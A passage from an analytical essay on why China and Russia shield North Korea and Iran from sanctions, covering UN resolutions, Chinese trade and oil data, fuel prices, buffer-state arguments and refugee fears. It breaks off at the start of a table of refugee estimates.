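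A defender of the argument could reply that Iran's leaders feared years of decline would eventually bring back the mass protests of 2009. If so, sanctions can work without bringing a government close to collapse, and a patron might tolerate sanctions of that kind. Pressure was also not the only thing that changed. The United States dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether, which made a deal much easier for Tehran to accept.

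However, Iran gave up only part of its nuclear program under the 2015 agreement. American officials estimated that the agreement's limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran kept its scientists and some of its enrichment plants, and it was able to exceed the limits again after the United States left the agreement. A government that hands over finished weapons loses far more protection, because an enemy could attack before the government rebuilt them. So Iran's case refutes the claim that rulers concede nothing unless their survival is at stake, but it is weak evidence about whether they would surrender an arsenal.

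North Korea's record is consistent with this distinction. According to North Korea's foreign minister, Kim offered at the Hanoi summit in February 2019 to dismantle the plants at Yongbyon that make bomb material if the United States lifted the 2016 and 2017 sanctions that hurt the civilian economy. Donald Trump rejected the offer, which would have limited production but left Kim the weapons he already had. Still, sanctions that China had voted for had apparently made Kim want a deal.

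Iran also shows that a patron does not control all the pressure on its client. The sanctions that hurt Iran most were American and European, which China and Russia could not veto. Washington threatened to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they handled Iranian oil payments, and China cut its purchases by about a fifth in 2012. The United States had used a similar method against North Korea in 2005, when it accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for Pyongyang, and the local authorities froze North Korea's accounts. The Japan Times (2017) counted this among the few measures that had drawn loud complaints from North Korea. But the method works best on a client that sells to many countries through ordinary banks, and by 2016 almost all of North Korea's exports went to China.

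### What China accepted in 2016 and 2017

The claim that China blocks every sanction that would endanger Kim's government is hard to disprove, because the government is still in power and anyone can say that the sanctions China accepted were never dangerous. Looking at how much trade China gave up and what it refused to give up is more useful.

| Resolution | Main new limits | What remained legal |
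|---|---|---|
| 2270, March 2016 | Ban on North Korean coal, iron and iron ore | Coal and iron sold for "livelihood purposes" |
| 2321, November 2016 | Coal capped at 7.5 million tons or about $400 million a year | Coal up to the cap |
| 2371, August 2017 | Full ban on coal, iron and seafood | Textiles, oil |
| 2375, September 2017 | Ban on textiles and most new work permits; refined fuel capped at 2 million barrels a year | Crude oil at its existing level |
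| 2397, December 2017 | Refined fuel capped at 500,000 barrels; ban on selling machinery and metals to the North; workers to go home within two years | Crude oil up to 4 million barrels a year |

China applied many of these sanctions. Its recorded imports from North Korea fell by 33 percent in 2017, to $1.72 billion, according to Maritime Professional's *China's Imports from N.Korea Plummet in December*. In 2018 they fell by another 88 percent. Brown's *UN Sanctions Continue to Devastate North Korean Trade* puts the 2018 total at $195 million, and NK News' *North Korean exports to China plummeted in 2018* puts it at $213 million. Either figure would be the lowest in at least 17 years. China also stopped selling most of what North Korean industry needs. It recorded sales of 20 trucks in 2018, compared with the usual 6,000, and its exports of electrical machinery fell from $338 million to $7.7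 million. Its sales of grain, sugar and cooking oil changed little.

These are Chinese customs figures, which leave out smuggling, and Beijing had an interest in appearing to comply. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for the effects inside North Korea. They used the firms named in state newspapers to work out which industries each county had, then compared nighttime satellite images from 2013 and 2019. Counties whose industries faced more export sanctions had dimmed more. They fitted a model of the whole economy to these differences and to market prices, and estimated that the sanctions had reduced manufacturing output by 12.9 percent.

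That loss is severe, but the same model predicts that a ban on all trade would have reduced output by 43.7 percent, so the sanctions China accepted did less than a third of the possible damage. Prices of goods that North Korea could no longer legally import also rose by 38 percent on average, but not in Pyongyang, where the elite lives. The paper's suggested explanation is that the government diverted supplies to the capital. If so, the sanctions had the least effect on the people whose loyalty Kim most needs.

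North Korea also kept importing far more from China than it exported there. This trade deficit reached a record $1.8 billion in 2018, and it is unclear how North Korea paid for it. It may have spent its reserves, or China may have supplied goods on credit or as gifts. Kim and colleagues calculate that having to close the deficit would have reduced North Korea's output by a further 9.1 percent.

### The livelihood exemption and the oil pipeline

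The first important exception was in the coal ban of March 2016. North Korea earned about $1 billion a year from coal, roughly a third of its export revenue, and sold almost all of the coal to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Why Did March 2016 U.N. Sanctions Not Curb China's Imports of Coal* explains that China had negotiated an exemption for purchases "exclusively for livelihood purposes" that did not fund the weapons programmes. Nobody defined "livelihood", and a Chinese importer had only to give customs a letter promising that the trade served the people's livelihood. From April to November 2016 China imported 15.0 million tons of North Korean coal, 6.5 percent more than in the same months of 2015, and its foreign ministry could accurately call the trade legal.

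The Security Council replaced this loophole with a cap on North Korean coal in November 2016, and China exceeded it the next month. The limit for December was 1 million tons, or $53 million. According to Brown's *Chinese Coal Imports from North Korea Surge in December, Despite Hard Sanctions*, China bought 2 million tons for $168 million.

In February 2017 Beijing announced that it would buy no more North Korean coal for the rest of the year, and American officials praised the decision. The Federation of American Scientists published an estimate that the suspension might cost Pyongyang only about $30 million once the excess purchases in December were counted. CSIS, a Washington research institute, noted that China had more coal than it needed and was closing hundreds of its own mines. The Cipher Brief's *Despite Promising Signs, China's North Korea Policy Unchanged* reported that China's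 total trade with North Korea grew by 37.4 percent in the first quarter of 2017.

China's conduct fits the argument well until the summer of 2017. The full bans that followed fit it less well, and oil became the main thing China protected.

The United States wanted to cut off all oil to North Korea, and The Japan Times describes the limits of September 2017 as a compromise with China and Russia. The final cap on refined fuel was 500,000 barrels, nominally an 89 percent cut from 2016, when the North imported 4.5 million barrels according to London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017). The cap on crude oil, 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons a year, cut little or nothing. The Diplomat's *China's November Customs Data and North Korean Sanctions Enforcement* (2017) cites an industry estimate that China was already sending about 520,000 tons a year by pipeline.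 Other estimates are nearer 600,000 tons, which would make the cap a modest cut if China observed it. Outsiders cannot check how much China sends because it has left crude oil out of its published export figures since 2014.

The pipeline itself makes a cut difficult. Katzeff Silberstein (2019), in *China's Sanctions Enforcement and Fuel Prices in North Korea*, cites an estimate that it must carry 30,000 to 40,000 tons a month in summer and 80,000 in winter to avoid clogging. Even with a four-month winter and the lowest summer flow, that comes to 560,000 tons a year, which is above the cap.

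North Korea produces hardly any oil. A refinery near the border turns Chinese crude into petrol, diesel and other fuels, so the North can make some of the refined products it is no longer allowed to import. Hayes and von Hippel (2017), in *Sanctions on North Korean Oil Imports*, estimated that the armed forces used about a third of the country's oil and nearly half of its kerosene and jet fuel. Farms need diesel to pump water into rice paddies, and lorries need it to carry the crop to market before it spoils. Because a full cut-off would threaten both the army and the food supply, many people have treated it as the sanction that could force Kim to choose between nuclear weapons and staying in power.

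Hayes and von Hippel estimated that even if China halved its crude deliveries, there would be little or no immediate effect on North Korea's nuclear programme or its army's ability to fight. They thought the army had enough fuel in storage for a year of routine use or a month of war, and that the government could save a great deal of oil by taking cars off the road and burning coal and wood instead. They expected people to walk instead of taking the bus, farmers to irrigate less, and more people to go hungry, but they did not expect unrest. They call their figures, which are extrapolated from 2010, very crude, and they did not model a complete cut-off lasting several years, which would be harsher.

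If the estimate is right, the sanction that Washington considered decisive and China refused might have starved civilians without achieving disarmament. The estimate also makes fear of collapse a poor reason to oppose a partial cut.

### What North Korean fuel prices show

Since China publishes no figures for its crude oil exports to North Korea, Katzeff Silberstein studied fuel prices in North Korean markets. Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet with sources inside the country, records petrol and diesel prices in Pyongyang, Sinuiju and Hyesan, usually every two weeks. He averaged prices across the three cities from January 2017 to December 2018. A military parade or a single late shipment should raise prices only briefly, so a price that stays high for months suggests that China is supplying less or policing smugglers more strictly.

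Petrol in North Korea cost 14,300 won a kilogram in early September 2017, when the country tested a nuclear weapon. The price passed 20,000 won within about ten days and reached roughly 24,000 in mid-October, then settled at 15,000 to 17,000. On 19 June 2018, the day Kim Jong Un arrived in China for his third visit, Daily NK recorded a price below 6,700 won, lower than in January 2017. A source told a South Korean newspaper that China had doubled its oil shipments after the visit.

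Changes in North Korea's fuel supply and prices do not match the dates of the resolutions. China's state oil company suspended fuel sales in June 2017, three months before the Security Council capped oil, officially because it doubted that North Korea could pay. The fuel price then more than halved between December 2017 and June 2018, although the Council's limits did not change. China seems to have applied more pressure than the resolutions required in mid-2017, when Washington and Pyongyang were threatening each other, and to have relaxed it once they were talking. NK News' *This is what sanctions enforcement looks like* also found signs of an effective Chinese fuel embargo between May and December 2017, which raised food prices too.

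In *Case Study* (2019), the annex on individual price changes, Katzeff Silberstein accepts that the data cannot establish beyond reasonable doubt that Chinese supply explains every change. The army hoards fuel when it expects sanctions, and probably did so in late June 2017, since the price began to climb before the missile test in early July. Demand also rises at harvest time and in winter. By 26 December 2018 petrol had risen back to 15,200 won, slightly above the average for the two years, although relations with Beijing were warm and the Council had added no sanctions. Katzeff Silberstein attributes that rise mainly to the season.

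Fuel prices in North Korea fell while China's official exports of refined products stayed well below the cap, so the Chinese government did not necessarily supply the cheaper fuel. Katzeff Silberstein, in *Fuel prices are dropping in North Korea, and that's a little odd*, guessed that smuggling had increased, perhaps because China had become less vigilant.

An article on Good Authority, a political science site, concluded from the fuel prices that Beijing adjusts its pressure to its interest in stability and not to the text of the resolutions. The claim that Beijing does not follow the text is well supported. The stability motive is less certain, because China had other reasons to be generous in June 2018. Kim had just met Trump, and Beijing did not want to lose influence over him. The timing also counts against one version of the argument, in which China relents only when the regime is in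 trouble. Pressure was highest when war seemed closest, as one would expect if Beijing was trying to stop the tests that might provoke an American attack.

### Sanctions as a way back to talks

China and Russia reply that they never meant sanctions to frighten Kim into disarming. Both explained their positions at the UN Security Council's *7638th meeting* (2016), where all fifteen members voted for the coal ban. China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, said that resolutions could not "fundamentally resolve" the nuclear issue, and proposed negotiating disarmament alongside a peace treaty to replace the Korean War armistice. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, called sanctions a means of bringing the North back to negotiations and said that governments should not use them "to choke off the North Korean economy". The American ambassador, Samantha Power, also named negotiations as the ultimate goal, but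 differed over how much pressure it would take to get there.

The reply has some logic. In the earlier example, Kim faced a 12 percent risk of losing power if he kept his weapons under the sanctions China allowed, and a 25 percent risk if he gave them up. If a security guarantee reduced the second figure to 10 percent, disarming would become the safer choice without any further sanctions. Limited pressure could then be enough, and the argument that a patron's sanctions can never disarm its client would be wrong. Iran's agreement combined pressure with an offer in a similar way, but it aimed only to limit Iran's nuclear programme.

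South Africa is the best precedent for giving up a finished arsenal. It dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the threat it had built them to counter was receding. But its government was also preparing to hand over power, so its example is unlikely to encourage Kim Jong Un to disarm.

A guarantee would work only if Kim believed it. Zhao (2020), in *China's Dilemmas over Stalled North Korean Denuclearization Talks*, observes that Chinese experts themselves say Pyongyang has never really trusted Beijing, let alone Washington, so it is puzzling that they expect an American promise to persuade it. A foreign guarantee also would not replace the weapons' value to Kim at home. Zhao could not tell whether Chinese experts believed in inducements or had settled on them because Beijing would accept nothing harsher. If sanctions were lifted first, Kim would decide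 whether and when to disarm.

China's conduct in 2019 is hard to reconcile with the idea that it uses sanctions to bring about talks. Hayes and von Hippel had predicted that Beijing might gradually cut oil supplies if Washington was committed to negotiating and Pyongyang was reluctant. By late 2019 North Korea had resumed missile tests and was refusing substantive working-level talks. China and Russia responded by proposing that the Council lift some sanctions. They could argue that the United States had given the North little in return for suspending its nuclear and long-range missile tests. Zhao suggested that China make its trade conditional on that suspension, and that any relief be temporary and reversible.

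## Buffer states and the fear of a pro-American successor

A patron may also resist pressure on a client because it fears what could follow. If Kim Jong Un's government fell, South Korea might absorb the North and extend its alliance with the United States to the Chinese border. If Iran's rulers fell, or made peace with Washington, Russia might lose a partner against the West. Writers call both clients "buffers", meaning territory that separates China from an American ally in North Korea's case and a partner against the West in Iran's.

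A territorial buffer state keeps a rival's troops away from its patron's border, as North Korea does for China. A state can also be a buffer in the sense of alignment, where the patron wants to stop it from becoming the rival's friend, regardless of its location. Iran can only be this second kind for Russia, because the two have had no shared land border since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Any North Korean government that kept foreign troops out would serve as a territorial buffer, so China does not need Kim in particular for that purpose. A client state's alignment with its patron depends much more on who governs the client. It also depends on the client staying on bad terms with the patron's rival, so a successful peace deal between those two could hurt the patron as much as a revolution.

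### The border China fought over

China has already fought one war to keep American troops away from its Korean border. In October 1950, an American-led UN force had driven back North Korea's invasion of the South and was about to cross the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas. Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the line, but not if only South Koreans did. The Americans crossed, and within weeks Chinese soldiers were fighting them. The 1953 armistice left the two Koreas divided near the old line.

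*Lips and Teeth* (Revere, 2019) traces the usual description of the alliance to a Chinese proverb, "if the lips are gone, the teeth will get cold", which Beijing used to justify the intervention. Revere, a former American diplomat, adds that the North has also been a vulnerability for China. In 2017 its weapons tests seemed likely to start a war that could put a unified, American-allied Korea on China's border.

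China does not oppose unification in principle. Mastro's *Why China Won't Rescue North Korea* quotes a July 2014 speech in Seoul in which Xi Jinping supported "independent and peaceful reunification". In Korean diplomacy "independent" usually means free of outside powers, which is hard to reconcile with American bases. The United States keeps tens of thousands of troops in the South under a defence treaty, and they might well stay after unification.

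### The quarrel over THAAD

China has also objected to American equipment in the South. Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, or THAAD, is an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles as they descend. South Korea agreed to host a battery in July 2016, six months after the North's fourth nuclear test, and the first parts arrived the following March. Washington and Seoul said they needed it to defend against North Korean missiles. China complained mainly about the radar, which it said could reach deep into Chinese territory and help the United States track Chinese missiles. China also feared that THAAD would draw South Korea into a joint missile defence with Japan and the United States.

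Beijing retaliated against South Korean businesses. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the authorities closed dozens of shops owned by Lotte, the company that had provided a golf course for the THAAD battery. The two governments repaired relations in October 2017 after Seoul, which kept the existing battery, said it was not considering more of them, membership of an American missile-defence network, or a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan.

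Relations between Beijing and Seoul were unusually warm until 2016. Mastro dates the peak of Chinese enthusiasm for unification to 2013–2015, when President Park Geun-hye was courting Beijing. China's need for a buffer therefore seems to vary with how close South Korea is to the United States.

### Chinese arguments for giving the North up

Some Chinese scholars have argued in public that the buffer is no longer worth keeping. In February 2013 Deng Yuwen, deputy editor of a journal of the Communist Party's Central Party School, wrote in the Financial Times that China should abandon North Korea. He thought modern weapons had made a buffer much less useful, and warned that a nuclear-armed North Korea might threaten China. He said soon afterwards that the journal had suspended him.

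Four years later Shen Zhihua, a Cold War historian, went further but kept his job. In a lecture in Dalian on 19 March 2017, he called North Korea China's "latent enemy" and South Korea a possible friend, according to Kitt of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. China Policy's *Shen Zhihua* summarises his argument that China needs calm neighbours to develop, and that its policy of "no unification, no war, no chaos" preserves an unstable situation on the peninsula. The transcript became the most-read item of the week on a Chinese site for academic essays.

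Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar, made a similar case to American readers in *China's North Korean Liability*, which Foreign Affairs published in 2017. He cited polls by the Global Times, a party newspaper, in which a growing number of Chinese saw North Korea as a severe threat to China. But he also found that many others thought disarming North Korea was Washington's job.

That September, Jia Qingguo of Peking University proposed that China talk to the United States and South Korea about what to do if North Korea collapsed. The Asan Forum's *Country Report* (2017) lists some of the questions he wanted to settle, such as who would decide the peninsula's political future and whether Seoul and Washington would remove THAAD as soon as the threat was gone. China Policy's *Debating North Korea* (2017) describes the response from Zhu Zhihua, a little-known scholar in Zhejiang province,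 who accused Jia of copying the Americans and of hinting at a military attack.

The case for keeping the buffer is partly ideological. The Asan Forum's *Limits of Chinese Patience Toward North Korea* describes North Korea as Beijing's "most prized buffer" on both ideological and geographic grounds. Wang (2018), in *China and the Prospects of Denuclearization of North Korea*, explains the ideological part by separating China's national interest from the Communist Party's interest in staying in power. In his view, the country would gain from working with Washington to disarm North Korea, but the party regards the United States as a threat to its rule and would suffer a "dreadful blow" if it lost its only treaty ally and fellow communist government. If so, Shen could be right that North Korea is a liability for China, and the leadership could still have reason to keep it as a buffer. However,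 Wang infers these priorities from Beijing's conduct, and a government worried only about American bases might behave in much the same way.

The public debate is poor evidence of what the leadership thinks. Revere argues that Shen could hardly have spoken so frankly, or posted the lecture on his institution's website, without official approval, and that Beijing probably let him do it to warn Pyongyang. That would explain why Shen fared better than Deng. When Kim began meeting foreign leaders in 2018, Beijing had more reason to court him than to warn him. Late that year, a senior Chinese official said privately that China had feared North Korea was "drifting away". Nobody was about to move troops into the North in 2018, so the territorial buffer was not in danger. The official was worried about North Korea's alignment, which means the second motive also applies to China to some degree.

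### Mastro's case that China would not save Kim

Oriana Skylar Mastro, an American specialist on the Chinese military, argued in early 2018 that American officials were relying on outdated assumptions about China: that it and North Korea were real allies, that it feared instability and refugees, and that it needed a buffer against the South. She thought all of these had been true twenty years earlier. She predicted that if there were a new Korean war or the North collapsed, Chinese troops would enter the North in large numbers, but for China's own purposes, and that they might fight Kim's army.

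She predicted that China would probably stay out if the two sides only exchanged missile and air strikes. If American ground forces seemed about to move north, she expected China to go in, partly to secure the nuclear sites and partly to have a say in what followed. One Chinese officer asked her, "Why should the United States be there but not us?" She described three Chinese army groups in the region bordering Korea, each with 45,000 to 60,000 soldiers, and thought they could occupy much of the North before American reinforcements reached the South.

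Mastro's main evidence was her conversations with Chinese officers, officials and scholars, none of whom had mentioned a duty to defend North Korea under the two countries' 1961 treaty. But her sources are mostly anonymous, and officers talking to an American had some reason to sound confident. Part of her case also became outdated. She pointed out that Xi had never met Kim, but three months after the article appeared Kim was in Beijing. They met five times in eighteen months, and Xi was still publicly backing Kim in 2026. In *China's Dangerous Double Game in North Korea*, written during Joe Biden's presidency, Mastro urged Washington to make Beijing either cooperate fully or obstruct openly.

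Warm relations in peacetime do not refute a prediction about war, and no war or collapse has tested it. Mastro's argument is weaker where she claims that China's growing power has "all but eliminated" the buffer rationale. She also writes that China's chief concern is the prospect of American forces in a unified Korea, that this best explains its reluctance to press Pyongyang, and that it would intervene to keep them out. Keeping those forces away is the purpose of a territorial buffer. Her evidence does support the view that Beijing could want the buffer without wanting Kim. In *China's Evolving North Korea Strategy*, Mastro (2017) suggests that if Beijing could not get unification on good terms, it would probably install a friendlier government in Pyongyang.

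### Would an American promise be enough?

If China only wanted a territorial buffer, an irrevocable American commitment to keep troops out of the North after unification should remove most of its objection to a North Korean collapse. In 2017, Mastro argued that China would no longer need a buffer state if it believed American forces would leave the whole peninsula after unification. She wrote that Washington should at least promise never to station troops north of the 38th parallel, though she doubted that this would be enough.

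The pressure condition, pN > qC, shows how much the promise would have to achieve. Take the patron from the earlier example, which refused sanctions with N at 10, C at 50, p at 0.10 and q at 0.03. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 35 of the 50 points it would lose in a collapse come from American troops moving into the North and the other 15 from other effects, such as refugees. If *r* is the chance that Washington breaks its promise, the patron's expected loss from a collapse, C, is 15 + 35r.

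| Chance of a broken promise (r) | C | qC | pN | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the promise is worthless) | 50 | 1.50 | 1.0 | Refuses |
| 0.6 | 36 | 1.08 | 1.0 | Refuses |
| 0.3 | 25.5 | 0.77 | 1.0 | Agrees |
| 0 (the promise is certain) | 15 | 0.45 | 1.0 | Agrees |

The patron agrees if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below about 52 percent, so Beijing would not have to trust Washington completely. But if the patron thinks sanctions have only a 4 percent chance of disarming the North, pN falls to 0.4 and it refuses even when the promise is certain to be kept. Many of the Chinese analysts interviewed in 2013 were about that pessimistic.

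The promise would be hard to believe because Washington would have to keep it after China had lost its means of enforcing it. Today China can support North Korea if the United States moves too close, but it would lose that option after unification. American policy also changes between presidents, as when Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, and during wars. In the summer of 1950 the United States was fighting to restore the border at the 38th parallel, and by October it was fighting to unify Korea.

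Washington also could not make commitments on behalf of a unified Korea. A government in Seoul that shared a long border with China might want American soldiers near that border, and could invite them. The United States could make its promise more convincing by withdrawing some forces in advance, but that would leave South Korea more exposed while the North was still armed.

German unification is a precedent that could either reassure or worry Chinese officials. The 1990 treaty on unification bars foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany, and the ban has broadly held. But the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) later admitted Poland and other countries further east, and Russia says Western leaders had assured it that this would not happen.

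Even a fully reliable promise about American troops might not satisfy Beijing. Some Chinese told Mastro that their government might accept a unified Korea that kept its American alliance but had no American bases. Wang thinks Beijing would accept unification under Seoul only if it were certain that the new state would side with China against the United States. If Wang is right, no promise about troops would be enough, because China wants the new state's alignment as well as a territorial buffer.

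### How a nuclear client brings American forces closer

If China protects North Korea to keep American power at a distance, the North's weapons undermine that policy. Seoul accepted the American THAAD missile defense battery because it feared North Korean missiles, and during the 2017 crisis the United States flew bombers closer to North Korea than it had before. Shielding Pyongyang from pressure makes it easier for Pyongyang to build the weapons that bring such forces in.

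Wang adds that China is now the only country with four nuclear-armed neighbours, and that a Japanese bomb may be the worst result it could suffer from North Korea's programme. A policy meant to reduce American influence in East Asia has thus left Beijing dependent on American goodwill to keep Japan from building nuclear weapons.

The buffer therefore affects both sides of the pressure condition. The prospect of American troops in the North raises C, the harm from collapse, and the prospect of a smaller American presence in the region raises N, the gain from disarmament. China might still reasonably care more about the first, because an American build-up is gradual and Beijing can bargain over it, as it did with Seoul in 2017, while the loss of North Korea could happen in weeks and would probably be permanent. Disarming the North also would not guarantee that American forces left, because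 they now have China to plan for as well.

The effect also depends on Washington. Revere noted in 2019 that the American alliance with South Korea was in trouble, even though North Korea was by then a nuclear power. He thought Beijing might use its repaired friendship with Pyongyang to weaken the alliance further.

### "A pro-American Iran"

People often summarize Russia's attitude to Iran with the sentence "A pro-American Iran is more dangerous for us than a nuclear Iran." Katz's May 2015 article *Russian Ambivalence About an Iranian Nuclear Agreement* quotes it third-hand. Georgy Mirsky, a Russian expert on the Middle East, had told the Washington Post in April 2015 that he heard an unnamed Russian diplomat say it "a few years back". The diplomat's seniority is unknown, and Mirsky did not share the view.

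Other reports show that the opinion was common in Moscow. Fyodor Lukyanov, a well-connected foreign policy editor, said in 2015 that many Russians were asking why they should help Iran and the United States reconcile, since an Iran that was no longer isolated would take its business to the West. He disagreed, saying that Russia did not want an Iranian bomb either and that Iran and the United States would come to terms "with us or without us". In October 2025, Iran International, a London-based Persian broadcaster opposed to the Iranian government, published a commentary recalling conversations with Russian scholars before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Several of the scholars had called reconciliation between Iran and the United States the worst outcome for Russia, worse than an Iranian bomb.

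This is decent evidence that Russian experts held the view, but much weaker evidence that it governed Kremlin policy. Most of the people who reported it were scholars describing other people's opinions, and Russian officials say the opposite in public.

The Carnegie Endowment (May 2025) made a more cautious version of the claim. It argued that Iran's isolation suits Moscow because it makes Tehran a reliable partner, while an end to sanctions would put more Iranian oil on the market and give Iran other choices. But it thought a complete failure of the nuclear talks would also be dangerous for Russia, because the United States might then use force. On this view, Russia would be most comfortable if Iran neither reconciled with Washington nor went to war with it.

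Russian fear of a war over Iran is older and better documented. In *Russia and the Iranian Nuclear Crisis*, Arbatov (2006) wrote that Russia certainly did not want Iran to have nuclear weapons, but that most of its elite would prefer a nuclear Iran to a war. He also described Iran as a counterweight to American and Turkish influence in the Caucasus and Central Asia, a milder form of the alignment motive. Arbatov, a former deputy chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, knew this elite well, but he did not address whether they would have preferred a nuclear Iran to one on friendly terms with the United States.

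### Zarif's accusation

Mohammad Javad Zarif, who negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement as Iran's foreign minister, is the most senior figure to accuse Russia of trying to wreck it. In February 2021 he gave a seven-hour interview for a government oral history project, which he expected to stay private for the time being. Iran International broadcast three hours of it that April. According to The Iran Primer's *The Zarif Tape and the Fallout*, he said Russia had invited Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's military operations abroad, to Moscow in July 2015 as part of a plan to "demolish" the agreement. The Iranian foreign ministry complained of selective editing. Zarif apologised repeatedly for the harm the tape had done but did not withdraw his claims.

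Zarif thought he was speaking in private, so his words deserve more weight than an ordinary political attack. But Soleimani went to Moscow after the agreement had been concluded, too late to prevent it, which is a problem for Zarif's account. In Iran International's *Zarif Claims Soleimani Intervened In Diplomacy, Russia Wanted To Destroy JCPOA*, Zarif links the visit to Russia's plan to use Iranian ground forces in Syria, where Russian aircraft began bombing that September. Moscow may have invited Soleimani simply to plan that campaign. Zarif was also on bad terms with Soleimani's organisation, the Revolutionary Guards, and he spends much of the interview complaining that they had undercut him.

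Zarif repeated the charge in public in October 2025. Iran International's *Russia seeks to keep Iran at odds with the world* (2025) reports his claim that Russia has two "red lines": Iran should never have normal relations with the world, and it should never enter a direct confrontation. This resembles the Carnegie Endowment's account from five months earlier. But Zarif was quarreling with Foreign Minister Lavrov at the time, and each had a reason to blame the other. UN sanctions had just returned through snapback, a mechanism Lavrov had called a "legal trap" and largely Zarif's work. In TASS's *Russia has always supported Iranian nuclear deal, Lavrov says*, Lavrov insists that Moscow had never wavered in its support for the agreement.

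### What Russia did about the deal

The American side described Russian help rather than sabotage. The White House's *Readout of the President's Call with President Vladimir Putin of Russia* (2015) records that Barack Obama thanked Putin the day after the agreement for Russia's "important role." Obama also told The New York Times, in remarks carried by TASS, that the powers would not have reached the agreement if Russia had not stuck with them, and that this had surprised him given their conflict over Ukraine. Pavel Baev of the Peace Research Institute in Oslo gave Russia less credit, telling Voice of America that its most valuable contribution was to refrain from playing the spoiler, which he attributed largely to outside pressure.

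Russian analysts writing at the time were closer to Obama's view. Topychkanov's *What Does Russia Really Want in Iran?* (2014) listed an Iranian bomb among the things Russia opposed, and observed that Moscow had neither shielded Iran nor disrupted the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) thought Russia was cooperating to avoid both a nuclear Iran and an American attack. After the agreement, Russia took in most of Iran's surplus enriched uranium, which was one of the hardest parts of the deal to arrange.

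Russia could have feared a pro-American Iran and still supported the agreement. Suppose a Russian official agreed with Mirsky's diplomat, and rated the harm of a pro-American Iran at 20 points and that of a nuclear Iran at 10. If he saw a 30 percent chance of a bomb without the agreement, and a 10 percent chance that the agreement would make Iran pro-American, he would expect 3 points of harm without it and 2 with it, so he should support it. The risk of reconciliation probably did look small in 2015, because Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, still treated the United States as an enemy.

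The alignment motive should also lead to a different sanctions policy than the territorial one. China's fear of American troops gives it a reason to resist any sanctions that might topple Kim. Russia can tolerate many sanctions on Iran, because American sanctions keep Western companies out and leave Iran with fewer partners. UN sanctions are less useful to Russia because they also forbid its own arms trade. Russia could earn Iran's gratitude by opposing the UN measures in 2025, with little risk of losing Iran to the West, because American sanctions stayed in place. Russia's votes are consistent with the fear of reconciliation, but it would probably have cast them anyway to protect its trade.

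China has a similar worry about Iran. According to Chatham House's *China is playing the long game over Iran* (2026), published the day before the war began, Beijing did not want Iran's government to collapse and a Western-aligned one to replace it. It also opposed an Iranian bomb, because a bomb could start a regional war that would cut off Chinese oil supplies, and might encourage Japan and South Korea to build their own.

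Russia still says it opposes an Iranian bomb, though less convincingly than before 2022. *Russia and the Iranian Nuclear Program* (Kovchegin and Mil-Man, 2026) describes a deliberate ambiguity. Russian diplomats say Iran should stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while former president Dmitry Medvedev and others predict with some satisfaction that American and Israeli attacks will drive it towards a weapon. These warnings make it harder to put pressure on Iran, and they let Moscow blame the West in advance for an Iranian bomb.

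Moscow has also offered to help with a settlement. In March 2026 Putin proposed to Trump that Russia take Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, and Trump turned him down. In June, Russia's foreign ministry welcomed a memorandum between Washington and Tehran aimed at ending their conflict, according to Sputnik's *Russia Welcomes US-Iran Memorandum Aimed at Ending Conflict* (2026). In October, a deputy foreign minister said Russia was ready to take the uranium or help others remove it, according to RT's *В МИД заявили, что Россия готова забрать иранский обогащённый уран* (2026).

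If Moscow feared reconciliation between Iran and the United States above everything else, it would have little reason to offer to take Iran's enriched uranium, which is one of the main obstacles to it. But the offer would make sense even if Moscow disliked the agreement, because custody of the uranium would give Russia a place in any deal and keep Iran dependent on it. Moscow has given up nothing so far by making the offer. In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country under any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

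## Refugees and loose weapons after a collapse

A collapse in North Korea could hurt China even if American troops never moved north of the 38th parallel, because large numbers of people might flee across the border and nuclear weapons might go missing. Freeman (2018), in *Developments in China's North Korea Policy and Contingency Planning*, put mass refugee flows first among five threats that Beijing saw in a Korean crisis. Mibae (2018), in *The United States and its allies need to understand China's North Korea*, also began his list of Chinese concerns with refugees, and named excessive sanctions as a possible cause.

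### From sanctions to flight

The fear is that sanctions could cut North Korea's income and fuel, so that factories close and less food reaches the towns. In early 2018 a scholar at Yanbian University, near the border, feared that stricter Chinese enforcement could lead to widespread starvation, according to Freeman. The government might then struggle to feed and pay the soldiers and police who stop people from leaving. If guards deserted or took bribes, many people would head for China, because minefields and two armies block the way south.

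*Flood Across the Border* (Thompson and Freeman, 2009) warned that deserting soldiers might join the refugees and bring their weapons. Armed North Korean soldiers had already been raiding Chinese border villages. If rival factions then fought for power, South Korean or American troops might enter the North to restore order. *China's Contingency Planning on North Korea* (Sun, 2018) expected Beijing to intervene if a civil war drove millions of people over the border, politically at first and militarily if the crisis worsened.

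China's border with North Korea is about 1,400 kilometres long and mostly follows two rivers, the Yalu and the Tumen. The Yalu is fairly wide and deep in its lower reaches, but the Tumen is less than 12 metres across in places and can stay frozen for months. Across the Tumen lies Yanbian, a Chinese prefecture where about 38 percent of the population was ethnically Korean in 2009. Kleine-Ahlbrandt says in *Hearing on China's Relations with North Korea* that Beijing feared both unrest among the more than one million ethnic Koreans in the north-east and a territorial claim to Yanbian by a unified Korea.

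None of these steps has to lead to the next. The famine of the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand North Koreans, and millions by some estimates, but the army held together and the government survived.

### How many people might come

Nobody counted the North Koreans who crossed into China during the famine. They hid from the Chinese police, many went back and forth, and China kept the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, from surveying the border area. Most estimates give the number in China at one time, so they understate the total who crossed.

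| Source of estimate | People covered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson | North Koreans in China, 1998 | About 75,000 |
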